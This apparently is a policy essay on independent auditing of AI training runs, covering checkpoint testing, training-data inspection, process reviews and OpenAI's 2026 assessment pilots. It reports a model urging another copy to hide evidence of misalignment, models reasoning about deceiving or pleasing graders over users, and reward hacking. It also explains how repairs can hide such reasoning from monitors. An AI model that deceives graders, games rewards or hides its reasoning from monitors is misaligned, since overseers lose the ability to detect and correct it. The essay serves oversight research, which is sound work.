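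However, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. The argument seems strongest where something in training has put pressure on the model's reasoning, and an outsider can't tell whether that has happened without inspecting the training.

### Checkpoints, data and decisions

Testing intermediate checkpoints is the easiest part of an assessment. The developer could run an auditor's fixed set of tests on its own checkpoints and return the transcripts. Letting the auditor query the checkpoints directly would be better, because an odd answer usually calls for a follow-up question. The tests can run while training continues, so they need not delay a release. Apollo Research thinks developers should start piloting the simpler version right away.

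Checkpoints can show that a bad tendency rose and then fell, but not why. The model may have lost the tendency or learned to hide it, and an auditor needs the training data to tell which.

The proposal ranks the data by sensitivity, from SFT examples through RL environments and reward models to scored rollouts. Rollouts are hard to interpret without knowing something about the training method. For example, a developer might discard a bad attempt or give it a low reward. Both look like rejection, but under a formula like Olmo 3's, only the low reward makes the behaviour less likely.

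Data inspection can also show whether training ever rewarded a behaviour that testers have seen only in contrived tests. It can help distinguish a local cause, such as one bad SFT dataset, from weak pressure spread across hundreds of environments. A local cause is much easier to fix, and Apollo Research worries that busy developers will conclude too quickly that they have found one.

The last part is a process review. Each time the developer changed course during training, it would record what its staff had seen and what they did about it, and share that record with the auditor.

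### How ordinary repairs can hide a warning sign

Suppose a monitor flags a model for reasoning about how to deceive its grader. Staff return to an earlier checkpoint, fix a faulty environment and resume training. The monitor flags the model again, so they add some examples of better behaviour. Each repair is sensible, and nobody has trained the model against the monitor. But staff keep making repairs until the flags stop, and a repair that only hides the reasoning will stop the flags as well as one that fixes the problem.

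Let a be the chance that a repair cures the problem and b the chance that it only hides the sign. Otherwise the sign remains and staff try again. Once the sign has gone, the chance that it is only hidden is

b / (a + b)

If each repair has a 30 percent chance of fixing the problem (a) and a 10 percent chance of hiding it from the monitor (b), repairing until the flag stops raises the chance of hiding the problem from 10 percent to 25 percent. For a stubborn problem, where a is only 5 percent, the chance rises to 67 percent. These figures are invented, and real repairs are not independent of each other, but the effect doesn't depend on anyone wanting to fool the monitor.

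The average number of repairs is 1/(a + b), which is 2.5 in the first case and nearly seven in the second. A long list of failed repairs is therefore a bad sign in itself. An auditor would find it only in a process review, because the finished model's training data might not include anything from the branches staff abandoned.

Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable. An auditor could reduce the problem by keeping one detector secret, since staff can't choose repairs by their effect on a detector they never see. The secret detector would still fail if a repair hid the reasoning completely.

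### An example of a narrow-slice inspection

Apollo Research suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently and sharing only the training data used between them, to limit what a developer has to reveal. Models' reasoning about the grader would be a good subject for this kind of inspection. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

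Suppose an auditor tests each checkpoint 5,000 times. The earlier one reasons about its grader in 100 attempts (2 percent) and the later one in 300 (6 percent), far too large a difference to be chance. Between them lie 200 training steps, each with 64 prompts and eight attempts per prompt, or 102,400 rollouts. The auditor runs a classifier over all of them and gets these invented results:

| Environment | Rollouts | Mention the grader, first 50 steps | Mention the grader, last 50 steps | Average reward with a mention | Average reward without, same prompts |
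|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, scored by hidden tests | 57,600 | 2% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Office reports, scored by a model | 32,000 | 3% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, scored against an answer | 12,800 | 1% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose two of eight attempts at one of the office reports mention the grader and score 0.70, while the other six score 0.45. The average is about 0.51, so under Olmo 3's formula the two get an advantage (A_i) of about 0.19 and the rest get about −0.06. Training then makes everything in those two attempts more likely, including the sentences about the grader.

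The auditor next reads the grader's instructions and finds that responses get marks for including a section on risks, even when the user didn't ask for one. A model that tries to guess what the grader rewards will tend to include that section.

This is still only a correlation. More careful attempts might both score better and happen to mention the grader. To check, the developer could return to the earlier checkpoint, correct the instructions and repeat the 200 steps a few times. If the later checkpoint then mentions its grader about 2 percent of the time, the auditor has found the cause. This test would take a small fraction of the compute used in a full training run.

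The slice can't show why the earlier checkpoint reasoned about its grader at all. Meinke's argument is about signs that disappear, so a slice where the sign fell matters more to it than one where the sign rose. An auditor should also ask for a slice where it fell and look for what changed. A corrected grader would suggest that the underlying problem was fixed, whereas a new batch of SFT examples with cleaner-looking reasoning would suggest that the model might only have learned not to mention the grader.

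### Protecting the developer's secrets

Training records are among a developer's most valuable assets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as rollouts, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as details of the algorithm or the source of the RL data.

Bulk information is fairly easy to contain because the auditor works on the developer's machines and the developer limits how much data can leave. At 10,000 tokens each, the rollouts in the example would take up about 4 gigabytes. An auditor allowed to remove one megabyte a day could take about 25 rollouts daily, or roughly 3 percent of the slice over four months. But that limit would not stop the auditor from removing the instructions to every grader, which would easily fit in a single megabyte.

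Technical limits cannot make an auditor forget what they have read. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. Apollo Research compares the problem to those faced by financial auditors and by factories that make chips for competing clients.

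The difficulty is that much of what an auditor most needs to know, such as which model wrote the SFT data or whether a grader saw the reasoning, can be stated in a sentence. Not every such fact is a valuable secret, though, and OpenAI has published facts of both kinds without obvious harm. A developer should therefore have to explain what a competitor would gain from each item it withholds. A record of which repairs worked is also short, but a competitor would value it highly, which casts some doubt on Apollo Research's view that process reviews are much easier to share than data.

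Other arrangements keep the auditor further from the data:

- **Developer-run graders.** The auditor writes instructions for a classifier, and the developer runs it on the training data and returns the scores, much as in the query test by EleutherAI and OpenMined. The auditor will still need some raw examples to improve the instructions. Apollo Research suggests returning those that score highest or on which classifiers disagree most. A random sample should go with them, because a behaviour that every classifier misses would appear in neither group.
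- **Old training runs.** A run that competitors have already overtaken is less sensitive. It is a good place to develop methods but can't vouch for the current model.
- **Secure rooms and enclaves.** In a secure room, the auditor reads records on a computer that the developer controls. An enclave, a protected part of a secure chip like those OpenMined describes, can hide its contents even from the machine's owner. It could keep the auditor's instructions secret from the developer as well as the data secret from the auditor.

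### The inspection in The New York Times's copyright suit

OpenAI has already let legal opponents search its training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other newspapers brought similar claims. Under court supervision, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines (simulated computers) so they could search the training data for the newspapers' articles.

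In a related suit by book authors, the two sides agreed on inspection terms in 2024. Inspectors would use a secured computer with no internet connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They would have to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers said their team had spent more than 150 hours on the search since the start of that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they had lost a week's work as a result. They did not think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

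This precedent weakens the claim that secrecy makes inspection impossible, since the inspectors worked for companies that were suing OpenAI. It also suggests that auditors should keep their own backups, in a form the developer can't alter. But a court could order the search and punish anyone who leaked the results, whereas an auditor has only a contract. The newspapers were also looking for copies of articles they already had, which is much easier than finding a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

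### Methods, auditors and selective results

There is no agreed method for assessing a training run. According to Apollo Research, developers won't share sensitive records until auditors have a proven method, and auditors can't develop one without the records. But auditors could already practise on Olmo 3, whose data, environments and checkpoints are public, although a method that works there might fail on a much larger model. A developer could then test the auditors on an old run with a fault it knew about but had never made public.

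Outsiders also might not find anything that a developer's own staff had missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's methods. Meinke accepts that developers know their systems better and have good reason to look for reward hacking that holds back a model's abilities, but thinks they have less reason to look for scheming. A reader of the proposal, park, replied that developers probably miss plenty of reward hacking too, because a single team shares blind spots. OpenAI's experience supports this reply, since the company found many of its rewarded cheats only when it searched old runs after the July incident.

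The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, says a million documents are as useless as none if the auditor can't talk to the people who understand them. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies have considered a rule against serving two companies at once, which would make the shortage worse.

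Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, which would help clients tell whether a large firm is also qualified.

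A developer that runs the graders itself could run them on only the records it likes. The auditor can catch careless omissions by counting the records, since the slice in the example should contain exactly 102,400 rollouts. The auditor could also note the identifiers of 100 random rollouts while on site and check that all of them appear in the results. If the developer had left out 5 percent of the records, the chance of all 100 appearing would be less than 1 percent. If it had left out only the worst 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 90 percent. To catch an omission that small, the auditor would need fingerprints taken of the records during training.

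### The pilots at OpenAI

Apollo Research did not expect a law to require these inspections in time, so it planned for voluntary ones. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, using checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
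| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with many transcripts from earlier training and test runs | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

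On paper, Apollo's pilot includes all three parts of its proposal. One of the four claims it set out to test is that training did not reward models for subverting their developer. METR's pilot comes closest to inspecting rollouts, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful rule for any such agreement. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. However, the agreement bans publishing about internal models, which is a serious gap because an internal model was behind most of the July incident.

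The access is narrower than the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to one critic, no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Much of the evidence for a process review would probably be in those messages, since staff discuss problems there before anyone writes them up. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

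By early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had reduced Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training, which OpenAI disputes. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* cites researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, who think the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo had recommended a narrow scope for a first trial of the method, but an assessment that narrow can't support a claim about all of a model's training, let alone about several models. Apollo plans to publish a separate report on training incentives, and its agreement lets it list the questions it couldn't assess.
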